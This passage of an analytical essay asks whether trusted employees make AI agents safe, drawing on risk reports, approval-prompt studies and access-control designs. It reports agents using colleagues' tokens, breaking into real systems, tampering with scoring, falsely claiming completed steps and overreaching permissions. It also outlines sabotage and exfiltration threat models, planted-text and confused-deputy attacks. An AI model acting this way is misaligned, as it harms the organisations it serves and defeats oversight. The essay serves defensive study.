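3. So few employees will misuse an agent, and the company can deal with those who do.
4. An agent that runs with an employee's credentials can't do anything that she couldn't already do herself.
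5. Therefore, letting employees use agents adds little to the risk that the company accepted when it gave them access.

The fourth premise is the most persuasive. A company that lets an engineer delete a database has already accepted that she might do so. It seems odd to trust her with the delete command but not with a program that enters it for her, especially since she already runs scripts that do the same.

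That premise is roughly true, although agents have sometimes found and used other people's tokens. The weak point is the step from the fourth premise to the conclusion. The company gave the engineer the delete command assuming that she would decide when to use it. When she uses an agent, the model makes many of those decisions. The first premise has a similar gap, because it leaves out harm that occurs when the person is neither malicious nor careless.

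### Who relies on it

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a public statement of the company's general approach, comes close to the argument in one line. The statement was new in early March 2025, when Fortune (2025) covered a former policy lead's criticism of it. OpenAI writes that if a model's risks become unacceptable in the future, even given its benefits, the company might run the model only in constrained environments, "limit to trusted users", or release things the AI has made instead of the AI itself.

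This claims much less than the trusted-insider argument does. OpenAI lists trusted users as one option and doesn't say they would be enough. It also puts human misuse and misaligned AI in separate categories, and its first example of misalignment is an AI that acts for its user with unintended bad consequences. Choosing trustworthy users helps with misuse, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it would help with misalignment. A comment in *On OpenAI’s Safety and Alignment Philosophy* interprets the line as leaving room for OpenAI to keep using models internally even when it knows they are misaligned. If that is right, OpenAI would have to rely mostly on its other controls.

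Anthropic depends partly on trust in the staff closest to its models. According to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, the protections for its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are meant to stop unsophisticated insiders and most attackers other than nation states. They aren't meant to stop "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. However, a second employee must approve requests for access to the weights.

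Companies can also build the argument into their software without stating it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The company runs filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. A setting that turned the filters off was meant only for internal use, but it also took effect on the platforms where contractors test and rate the models. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people used the models there without the filters. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of those vendors had no screening that could stop someone who wanted such a weapon.

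Anthropic later had a model search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This somewhat supports the trusted-insider argument, because even weakly vetted people seem to have behaved well. However, a few contractors on the same platforms exploited a flaw to get a key and used models outside their assigned work. Anthropic had also extended an internal privilege to thousands of people it hadn't vetted, and apparently didn't notice for eleven months.

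### What vetting establishes

Before a company gives an employee access to sensitive systems, it typically checks her record and references, interviews her and watches how she works in her first months. These checks give it some evidence about her intent and judgement, how seriously she takes the threat of punishment, and whether she has learned the workplace's unwritten rules. Not all of these qualities carry over to an agent that uses her credentials.

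An employee's intent influences the agent through the task she sets. If she is honest, she won't tell it to steal customer records, which rules out an important class of harm. But the model chooses how to carry out the task, and it may take steps she didn't intend. The Anthropic employee who asked for a pull request, for example, presumably didn't intend to use a colleague's token.

The employee's judgement affects which tasks she delegates and how she words them. After that, much depends on the model's judgement. Vetting the employee provides no evidence about that, though the company can get some from the developer's tests and its own experience. Employees also have different weaknesses, so a thousand of them are unlikely to make the same bad decision in the same week. But if they all use one model, a flaw in it affects all their agents, and an update can change how every agent behaves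 overnight.

An employee's fear of punishment doesn't obviously carry over to her agent, since a model has no salary or reputation to lose. Developers can partly substitute for this fear by penalising bad behaviour in training. An employer can also hold the employee responsible for what her agent does, which may make her more careful about what she delegates. But the threat of dismissal can't make her stop a step she doesn't know the agent is taking.

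Unwritten rules carry over least reliably from employee to agent. An employee may know that a shared folder is open to her only because nobody got round to restricting access, or that a server that looks idle runs the payroll at the end of the month. The agent won't know these things unless she tells it or it finds them written down. A model learns general norms in training, such as not using other people's passwords, but it doesn't always follow them, as the pull-request case showed.

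### Why employees have more access than they use

Companies can't predict everything each employee will need. If an engineer had to request permission for every file, she would spend much of the day waiting, and other people would spend much of theirs handling her requests. Companies therefore grant access by role and let it last for months or years. For example, a personnel officer may be able to open every employee's record because any employee might contact her. Her employer trusts her not to look up her neighbour's salary.

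Let $P$ again be the set of tool calls that the employee's credentials permit, and let $D$ be the set that she would be willing to make by hand. When she works by hand, the company is exposed only to $P \cap D$, which may be a small part of $P$. Her permissions are already too broad, but her discretion limits the resulting risk. When an agent works with her credentials, the company is exposed to $P \cap M$, where $M$ is the set of calls that the model might make. Vetting the employee gives the company evidence about $D$ but not about $M$.

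Anthropic acknowledges that limited access can't be its main protection. Mythos Preview has no permission to manage access controls, but it has the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that the risk report considers. The company also occasionally gives it relatively sensitive internal access.

Anthropic has since reduced some of this access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in early April and for a time redirected about 150 product engineers. Among other changes, Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. Standing access is permission that stays in place between tasks. One reason for the effort was that internal agents had reached a scale that traditional access and monitoring methods "weren't built for".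 Another was that Anthropic expected well-resourced outsiders to try to steal Mythos. Nothing in its account suggests that it had come to trust its staff less.

The most trusted employees also tend to have the most access. If a company lets only them use a new agent, it is choosing the users least likely to misuse the agent, but it may also be giving the agent the company's most powerful credentials.

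### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, each employee's agent takes 200 actions a day, and one action in 100,000 falls outside the task scope. The expected number of out-of-scope actions is

$$1{,}000 \times 200 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 2 \text{ a day}.$$

That is about 500 in a year of 250 working days, even if every employee is honest. Each employee would see one only about once every two years, and could reasonably say that her agent almost never does anything wrong.

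Now suppose that some employees are malicious and that each of them deliberately misuses an agent once a day. With $N$ employees, $a$ actions per employee, an out-of-scope rate of $r$ and a malicious share of $m$, the daily total is

$$N a r + N m.$$

| Malicious employees | Agents' own out-of-scope actions | Deliberate misuse | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1% (1 person) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
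| 1% (10 people) | 2 | 10 | 12 |

Better vetting lowers $m$, which reduces the second term. If a company reduces the share from 1% to 0.1%, the total falls from 12 to 3 a day. But vetting can't bring the total below 2, because the first term doesn't depend on $m$. That term grows with the number of actions, so a company that lets its agents do twice as much should expect 4 a day from it.

The totals count actions rather than harm, which favours the critic of the trusted-insider argument. An employee who deliberately steals data will probably do more damage than an agent that closes the wrong ticket. If one deliberate act did as much harm as 100 of the agents' own mistakes, a single malicious employee would account for about 98% of the harm in the second row. Vetting could then remove nearly all of the harm while leaving most of the incidents.

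The rate of one in 100,000 is made up, but it falls between two ceilings that Anthropic gave for Mythos Preview. These were 0.01% of completions for attempts to get around restrictions and 0.0002% for unauthorised data transfers. At this company, they would allow up to 20 attempts and 0.4 transfers a day. These conversions count each action as one completion, which is only approximate, and assume that an ordinary company's work resembles Anthropic's.

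### What trusted staff do contribute

The calculation treats $r$ as fixed, but good employees can reduce it. Someone who knows the systems can tell an agent to delete only the branches on her own computer, which a newcomer might not think to specify. Several of the incidents at Anthropic began with a vague instruction, but others happened despite explicit warnings, so clear instructions help but don't reliably prevent incidents.

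Trustworthy employees also make mistakes when they set up agents. After its security problems in the summer of 2026, Anthropic began building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

Staff are most useful for noticing faults and reporting them. Anthropic writes that its employees "do not blindly trust" what Mythos Preview produces and usually review it. They know its common faults, such as writing insecure code and overclaiming research results. The company learned partly from user reports that the model ignored instructions in order to get past obstacles. It then added training exercises that penalised the model for gaining extra permissions, cleaning up destructively and expanding tasks without being asked. The worst incidents involved versions that predated some of the most effective training changes.

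OpenAI had a similar experience with the long-running model whose internal use it paused. A limited group of internal users found failures that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI built new tests from those failures. A malicious user would have had little reason to report such failures, and a careless one might have overlooked them.

However, a report usually comes after the agent has acted. That is soon enough to restore a deleted branch, but too late if outsiders have already read a confidential file. Anthropic says its automated monitoring also mostly reviews sessions afterwards, and considers it unsuitable for actions that can't be undone. Anthropic also expects employees' caution to become a weaker protection as models get more reliable and people check them less.

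### The threat in Anthropic's risk report

According to Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic's formal safety policy had until then come into force mainly to address high-stakes human misuse, a risk that vetting users reduces. Bowman and his colleagues instead assessed the risk that a model would take harmful actions of its own.

The Mythos Preview risk report continues that work. Its threat is a model that has powerful access inside an organisation and uses it to exploit, manipulate or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. No malicious employee is necessary. Anthropic considers six ways this could happen:

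- the model does safety research badly on purpose, across many tasks;
- it sabotages a few important pieces of safety research;
- it plants weaknesses in code for later models to exploit;
- it corrupts the training data of later models;
- it copies its weights to an outside server and runs there;
- it runs a hidden copy of itself on Anthropic's own systems.

Anthropic assesses the risk by estimating how likely the model is to attempt any of these things and how likely an attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. It doesn't treat the honesty of the person using the model as a separate factor in either estimate, although it counts employees as reviewers who might catch an attempt. The company judged the overall risk very low, but higher than for its previous models.

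The report's verdict excludes honest mistakes and intentional misuse, so it would not cover an agent that wrongly deleted a database because it had confused two systems. It partly covers overreach, because Anthropic counts harmful side effects of misaligned actions whether or not the model intends them. For example, Anthropic thinks a model could get round a security restriction to finish a task and leave a permanent weakness behind, although it considers this unlikely.

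The focus on the most serious threats also affected what reached human reviewers. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. Anthropic's monitor flagged both incidents, but the next stage, which selects cases for researchers to read, left them out. The company thinks this probably happened because that stage emphasised the high-risk pathways. Most employers would care a good deal about mass deletions, whatever the model's motives.

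The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticises the August report for being similarly narrow. He argues that its threat model concentrates on intentional harm, when recent failures at OpenAI mostly involved models causing harm incidentally while pursuing other goals. He accepts that harm from known misalignment is probably low if only catastrophes count.

### A review of the model before staff could use it

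Anthropic used to let staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready, including in coding agents that could act without approval for each step. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a 24-hour review before making the model available for agents across the company, to reduce the risk of a misaligned model acting against the company from inside its own systems.

During the review, only a small testing group could use the model. A team from alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and security ran about a dozen sets of checks in parallel. They replayed a week of real requests from internal coding sessions, tested whether the model would deliberately underperform, and tried to get it to steal its own weights or Anthropic's most important cryptographic keys. Research leaders reviewed the findings before lifting the block.

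The model refused to steal the weights or keys, even under pressure, and the team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The team did find that the model sometimes claimed to have completed steps it hadn't. They recommended going ahead.

Anthropic gives several reasons why the review missed the worst behaviour, which appeared only in later use. Very long sessions are hard to imitate in automated tests, the worst actions are rare, and a 24-hour limit encouraged the team to look for blatant failures. Keeping the testing group small also made it harder to try the model on the full variety of work that employees would give it. A longer review would help with some of these problems but not the last, so in practice the trusted employees were also testing the model when they used it.

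Anthropic delayed use of Mythos Preview so that it could review the model, even though the people waiting to use it had already passed the company's vetting. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls this review an important and overlooked detail. It is relevant to the trusted-insider argument because Anthropic could have skipped the delay if trust in the users had been enough.

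### Do models pursue goals of their own?

A defender of the trusted-insider argument could reply that the most serious danger, a model with its own agenda, is hypothetical. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that it wasn't seeing this in practice. In its April risk report, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview probably had no dangerous coherent goals, the same view it had reached earlier about Opus 4.6.

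The Next Web reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to incidents in cybersecurity tests, including some in which its own models broke into real systems. It said its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that the higher rating reflected uncertainty.

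On 31 August, Anthropic named two alignment failures behind those incidents. One was motivated reasoning, in which models that had been told their surroundings were simulated may have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to solve a narrow task. Like the other break-ins from test environments, these incidents are weak evidence about office agents, especially since the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking. But they do show how far a model may go to reach a goal that somebody gave it.

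Anthropic also tested one way that a model could acquire an unintended motive. It trained a model on 80 real training exercises that allowed cheating, and the model became strongly motivated to get high scores. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other systems and tampered with the process that scored it. Anthropic's public models didn't behave this badly in the same cybersecurity simulations. Because Anthropic chose the flawed exercises on purpose, the experiment shows a possible cause of misalignment but not how common it is.

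In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic reported that biased reasoning had decreased across its models over time. It also admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

The March statement therefore still holds in a narrow sense, since Anthropic hasn't reported a model in ordinary use that pursued an agenda unrelated to its task. This is only moderately reassuring, because Anthropic's tests have missed serious problems before. The trusted-insider argument still fails, because an agent that will do too much to finish an honest employee's task is dangerous even without a separate agenda.

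### Which risks trust reduces

Trust in staff has very different effects on different risks:

| Risk | What trustworthy staff change | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| An employee deliberately misuses her agent | They remove most of it | People whom vetting misses, and stolen accounts |
| A colleague gets data that she isn't allowed to see | Fewer people try | Innocent questions with restricted answers |
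| The agent overreaches | They set clearer limits and report problems sooner | Steps that nobody asked for or noticed in time |
| The agent makes an honest mistake | They supply better information | Facts that nobody thought to mention |
| An outsider plants text | Very little | Nearly all of it, because ordinary work sets off the attack |
| The model has its own goal | Someone may notice | Whatever the model does before then |

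OpenAI's option of limiting a model to trusted users makes most sense when the main danger is what people might ask for, such as help with a weapon or a cyberattack. If the main danger is what the model does while carrying out a reasonable request, the company also has to limit the agent's actions.

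## Does asking the employee to approve each action restore the limit?

The program around the model can limit an agent's actions by pausing before each tool call to ask the employee for permission. She sees the command with its values and allows or refuses it. The check seems well placed because she knows what she asked the agent to do, which is information the server lacks.

In the earlier notation, approval shrinks the company's exposure from $P \cap M$ to $P \cap M \cap A$, where $A$ is the set of calls the employee approves. If $A$ equalled $D$, the calls she would be willing to make by hand, her judgement would again limit how her access is used. But approving a command takes much less thought than writing it. To delete a database by hand, she has to decide to do it and type the command, whereas approving the deletion takes one click.

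### How often people approve

Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked for approval by default. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. When the agent presented plans for approval instead, users rejected 39% of them.

Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. In the invented company described earlier, one action in 100,000 fell outside the task scope. If every action needed approval, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.999% of them. Newer models may also have made fewer bad requests, so the rise from 93% to 97% doesn't prove that people became less careful.

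The rejected plans show that users don't approve everything. But a user might reject a plan because she prefers a different approach, rather than because she thinks the plan is unsafe.

By June 2026, 62% of users had either run Claude Code with approval prompts turned off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. These users have in effect approved calls that they never see. Claude Code has since stopped prompting by default. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), every plan from version 2.1.283 starts in auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions.

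### The study of 1,053 testers

To compare people with auto mode, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

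The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers would have added little to auto mode because they refused only about 5% of the commands it allowed.

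The testers also did worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue, the usual explanation for careless approval, can't be the main one here, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. The size of the decline is uncertain because each tester saw only one planted command. The figures therefore compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

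Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than an employee would be with her company's database. On the other hand, knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands each side refused in the study, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In an earlier test on 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, so it was not blocking everything.

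The study also used obviously dangerous commands that anyone should refuse, whatever the task, so it did not measure whether people can recognise a reasonable-looking command that goes beyond what they asked for.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

### The comparison of real sessions

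Anthropic's figures for flagged customer sessions support the same conclusion. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic counted harm as serious if its severity was 7 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, and the gap appeared at every severity level it tested.

This comparison is observational because users chose their own mode. They may prefer manual approval for work on production systems, where mistakes do more damage, and that alone could produce the gap. If Anthropic's safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, the share with serious harm would also be lower there even if auto mode prevented nothing. Some users in manual mode had set rules that let commands run without a prompt, so the harmful action may have run without anyone's approval. The figures show that manual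 mode doesn't reliably prevent serious harm, but not how much of the difference is due to auto mode.

### What independent studies found

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) came closer to testing task scope. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them.

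The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the overreach and allowed 40%. They allowed 94% of the necessary actions, so they weren't simply refusing everything. Their decisions varied a lot with the action:

| Action beyond the task | Share who approved it |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
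| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% |

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. A participant might have been glad that the assistant offered to call the airport, and an action she understands and wants is within the task scope even if she hadn't thought of it. But other approvals contradicted what participants had said they wanted. Another group of 35 participants set general rules before the day began and mostly told the assistant to ask. In 56 cases, the assistant asked a participant to approve an overreach action that she had earlier said it should never take, and participants approved 24 of these actions. Participants reported feeling in control under every arrangement Yan tested, including the one that blocked the least.

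Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they saw only 18 actions, each described in plain language with the recipient or amount. But the simulation had no real consequences, and Yan chose participants who don't work in software, so the 60% may not apply to an engineer reading shell commands.

Approval would reduce the number of out-of-scope actions but not eliminate them. If people stop a share $s$ of these actions, the invented company would still have $N a r (1-s)$ a day. Its two daily actions would fall to 0.8 at Yan's rate of 60% and to about 1.7 at the testers' rate. Yan's participants also took about eight seconds to make each decision. At that speed, an employee with 200 prompts a day would spend 26 minutes a day reviewing them and would see a bad action about once every two years.

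In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 64% of the 203 developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were only slightly less likely to say they often approved actions without close review (61%, compared with 67% of the others), and the difference is small enough to be chance.

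Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to arise just because heavy users hear about more problems and approve more actions. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to review requests less closely.

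*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. Both surveys rely on self-reports from volunteers rather than a random sample, and people probably overstate how carefully they read.

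### What does an approval cover?

An employee who reads the request still has to work out whether it matches what she wanted. Auto mode had to make a similar judgment, and misjudging what the user had consented to was the main reason it missed 17% of Anthropic's 52 overeager actions. It read too much into vague instructions and sometimes treated a user's approval of one action as permission for a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewriting the check's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

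The 52 cases weren't a random sample, and even a random sample that small would leave the true miss rate plausibly anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also don't allow a fair comparison with people, because employees had already caught some of the actions by refusing them. Anthropic conceded in March that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully.

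*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study by outside researchers, tested the same weakness by giving Claude Code requests with a clear purpose but an unclear target, scope or risk. Yan reports that the check missed some of the actions that exceeded the user's authority.

The employee has an advantage over auto mode because she knows what she meant by "clean up", or can decide when the agent asks. But she can use that advantage only if the approval prompt shows her what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that clears old build files and recompiles a program. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another the same command deletes the source code and its history. Someone who reads only the command can't tell which will happen, because a separate file in the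 project defines what "clean" means.

An approval can also allow later actions that the employee would have refused, for example if she clicks "don't ask again" after a harmless shell command. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the user may only have been tired of the prompts.

### Acceptable steps that add up to a leak

Approving calls one at a time can fail even when the employee understands each of them. In the bug-report example, the engineer might see these prompts:

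| Request | Why she might approve it |
|---|---|
| Read bug report 112 | Sorting the reports is the task |
| Search the private repository for the faulty function | Someone may already have fixed it |
| Read the file that contains the fix | The agent needs to check that it is the same bug |
| Post a comment on report 112 | Replying to reports is part of the work |

The harm comes from combining the third and fourth steps. She could stop the leak at the last prompt, which contains the text of the comment, but only if she recognises that text as private code and remembers that the report is public. If the agent has labelled forty other reports since it read the file, she could easily miss the leak.

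Many safety controls judge actions one at a time. OpenAI argues that its long-running model, which can work for hours or days, can take steps that each look acceptable but together produce something the user would not approve. It therefore wants the check to consider where the whole sequence is leading. Its own example, in which the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions, fits the argument imperfectly because a scanner blocked one of the steps. The general point still holds, and it applies to people who approve actions one at a time as well as to automated checks.

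Refusing a step has a similar weakness. If the engineer refuses to let the agent read the private file, she may mean that it shouldn't use private code at all, but the agent may just look for another way to get the code. Salerno and colleagues recommend that software let users reject a whole approach as well as a single action.

### When review helps

People review requests more closely when they see a reason to. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This scrutiny helps more with deletions than with an agent reading a confidential file, since almost all respondents were more comfortable granting read-only access.

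Giving reviewers something concrete to inspect also seems to help. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, developers who examined diffs, which show what changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review. This is a correlation, so careful developers may just be more likely both to examine diffs and to review risky actions closely.

Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough. In another of Yan's groups, a model handled the routine actions and asked participants about ten of the 18, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants still approved those seven actions 46% of the time, slightly more often than the people who had to decide on all 18.

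A visible failure can make people more alert, though perhaps only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code which still passed the tests provided. The programmers found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 tasks, averaging 10.8 minutes on those tasks and 5.8 on the ones where they didn't. In most of the tasks where they missed the fault, they were highly confident in the result. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden fault. These numbers are small, and the programmers were reviewing finished code rather than approving actions.

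Employees can also supervise an agent without approving every step. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, identifies four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning the work together, watching it happen, and reviewing it afterwards. In an Anthropic study covered by Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. An employee who approves a plan can consider the steps together, which is difficult with individual prompts, but the agent may later depart from the plan. Watching the agent helps only if the employee notices the problem before the action runs.

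Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems, even though people in a study stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. But an engineer makes such changes less often than she runs routine commands, and she has more to lose than a paid tester if a change goes wrong. Neither Anthropic's tester study nor Yan's simulation measured how well people review under those conditions.

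## Which designs prevent the misuse, and which cases do they miss?

Approval prompts rely on a person to notice that a tool call goes beyond what she asked for. Several designs instead have software outside the model make this check, by limiting whose authority a call may use or what that authority may be used for. The repository example is a fair test of these designs because the engineer asks the agent only to label new bug reports and close duplicates, but the agent posts private code on report 112.

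### Requiring both parties to hold the right

The simplest rule lets a call go ahead only if the requester and the agent both have the right to make it. In the notation of *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, a call passes if

$$(s_{user}, s_{target}) \in R \quad \text{and} \quad (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in R.$$

This rule blocks every call that meets the framework's definition of a confused deputy, because in such a call the first condition fails and the second holds. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) extends the rule to longer chains by limiting a deputy to the rights that everyone in the chain has.

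The rule stops the contractor in the repository example, who has no right to read the private code.

Limiting the agent to the requester's rights does not prevent overreach, an honest mistake or misuse by a model with its own goal. In these cases, the requester is the engineer whose credentials the agent uses. The agent therefore has exactly her rights, and the server still allows every call it allowed before.

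Text that a stranger plants in a report also passes the check, because the system attributes the task to the engineer who asked the agent to label reports. A company could try to count the stranger as a requester, which would stop the agent from reading private code, since he can't see that code. But he can't label reports either, and his text influences which label the agent chooses. If the check limited the agent to his rights after it read his report, the agent couldn't do the labeling the engineer asked for.

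The rule would also be too strict for the agent that tells employees how much holiday they have left. Gallo handles this by recording what a requester is entitled to cause, which can include things she can't do directly. His example is a payment gateway, which moves money for a customer who is entitled to cause the payment but has no access to the bank's systems. Somebody still has to translate "may ask for her own holiday balance" into rights on the personnel database, and Gallo leaves writing and checking such translations to later work.

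The check also requires the requester's identity, which is harder to establish when one agent hands work to another. *EAIR* (2026) describes a test of this. An employee's assistant can search only a public directory, so it must pass her request to a specialist agent that can read the target's full record. The test varies whether her identity and permissions are included with the request, and each record contains unique markers that would reveal a leak.

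Gallo proves that when a program may hold rights of its own besides those that came with a request, a service needs some information about where the request came from to tell a permitted use of a right from a confused-deputy use. If the service checks only which rights the program holds, the two uses of the same right look identical, so it must allow both or refuse both.

### Tokens that work at only one service

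The Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s *Authorization Security Considerations* (July 2026) requires an agent's software to name the service it wants a token for. A server must reject tokens issued for a different service. If the server needs to call another service, it must get a separate token rather than forward the one it received.

This rule limits the damage from a stolen or misused token. Without it, an attacker who compromised one service could take the tokens sent to it and use them elsewhere. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that forwarding tokens makes incidents harder to investigate, because the second service's logs may show the wrong source for a request.

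The rule makes no difference in the repository example. GitHub hosts both repositories, so a token valid only at GitHub allows both the read and the comment.

The best-practices document has a section on the confused deputy problem, but it concerns a different attack. Some MCP servers are proxies that connect many agents to an outside service under one fixed identity. The attack works as follows:

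1. The employee approves the proxy once, and the outside service leaves a cookie in her browser that records her consent.
2. An attacker registers his own program with the proxy, gives his own web address as the place to send the result, and sends her a link.
3. When she opens the link, the service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
4. The proxy sends an authorization code to the attacker's address. He exchanges it for a token and can then act as her.

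The remedy is for the proxy to ask her separately about each program that wants access. The attack is a real confused deputy problem, similar to the forged bank request in Alice's browser, but it doesn't require a language model. Asking about each program doesn't help when an approved agent follows planted text.

The rules also leave out many agents. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, and it says that servers using standard input and output should take their credentials from the environment instead. Tools running on an employee's own computer usually use standard input and output, so the token rules may never apply to a coding agent on an engineer's laptop.

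### Checking the values in each call

Per-call authorization checks, outside the model, whether a particular tool call with particular values may run. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three sets of tools for building agents and found that none included this check by default. The three were LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe.

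LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all let a developer choose which tools an agent can use. Mellafe Zuvic calls this "capability gating", though it has little to do with capabilities in Hardy's sense. In LangChain, the program looks up the tool named in the model's output, usually checks that the values have the right form, and runs it, so a well-formed account number gets through even if it belongs to a thief rather than a supplier. LlamaIndex works in much the same way. Stripe's toolkit can restrict the types of action an agent may take, but within those types it passes on whatever amount or customer the model supplies.

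Developers can add their own checks to all three, and Mellafe Zuvic presents the gap as a default that needs hardening, not a specific vulnerability. He also couldn't inspect Stripe's remote server, which may do more. Still, the result agrees with Dantuluri and Sundi's separate findings on agent frameworks.

His own check, ScopeGate, sits between the model and the tools. It puts each call through these stages:

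1. **Scope:** is the tool on the list that the operator wrote? If not, ScopeGate refuses the call.
2. **Authorization:** are restricted values, such as the destination account, on the list of permitted ones?
3. **Money ceiling:** for a payment or refund, is the amount a real number between zero and the limit?
4. **Idempotency:** if the action needs protection against repetition, does the call come with a trusted key that lets the system recognise a duplicate?
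5. **Default deny:** ScopeGate allows only calls that pass every stage, and treats any error as a refusal.

Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran it, but ScopeGate refused the same call because the account wasn't on its list of allowed accounts. He then tried 48 prepared bypasses, such as altered spellings and invalid amounts, and none worked. One had worked on an earlier version, where a careless comparison let through a payment whose amount was "not a number".

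In a further test, another language model attacked ScopeGate over 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. All 29 of its unauthorized attempts failed. Of the other 11 rounds, nine produced malformed calls and two produced legitimate calls. ScopeGate allowed both legitimate calls, and in separate trials it allowed all ten legitimate calls.

These results come from a single author testing his own design with simulated payments. Because ScopeGate just compares values with a list, the tests mainly detect coding errors, such as the one with invalid amounts. They don't measure how often a company would write the wrong list, and ten legitimate calls are too few to estimate how much real work the check would block.

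In the repository example, an operator could write a rule that allows reads only from the public repository. That would stop the leak whatever caused it, because ScopeGate's decisions don't depend on why the model made a call. Mellafe Zuvic points out that ScopeGate would block the same call from a model that someone had tampered with in training.

Blocking the agent from reading private code would prevent the leak, but the agent could then no longer check whether someone had already fixed a bug. If the operator permits that read, the leak goes through, because the last call posts a comment to a permitted repository and ScopeGate has no list of permitted comment texts. ScopeGate would also let the agent close every report older than a year. The agent is allowed to close any duplicate report, so a list of report numbers can't separate the reports it should close from the ones it shouldn't.

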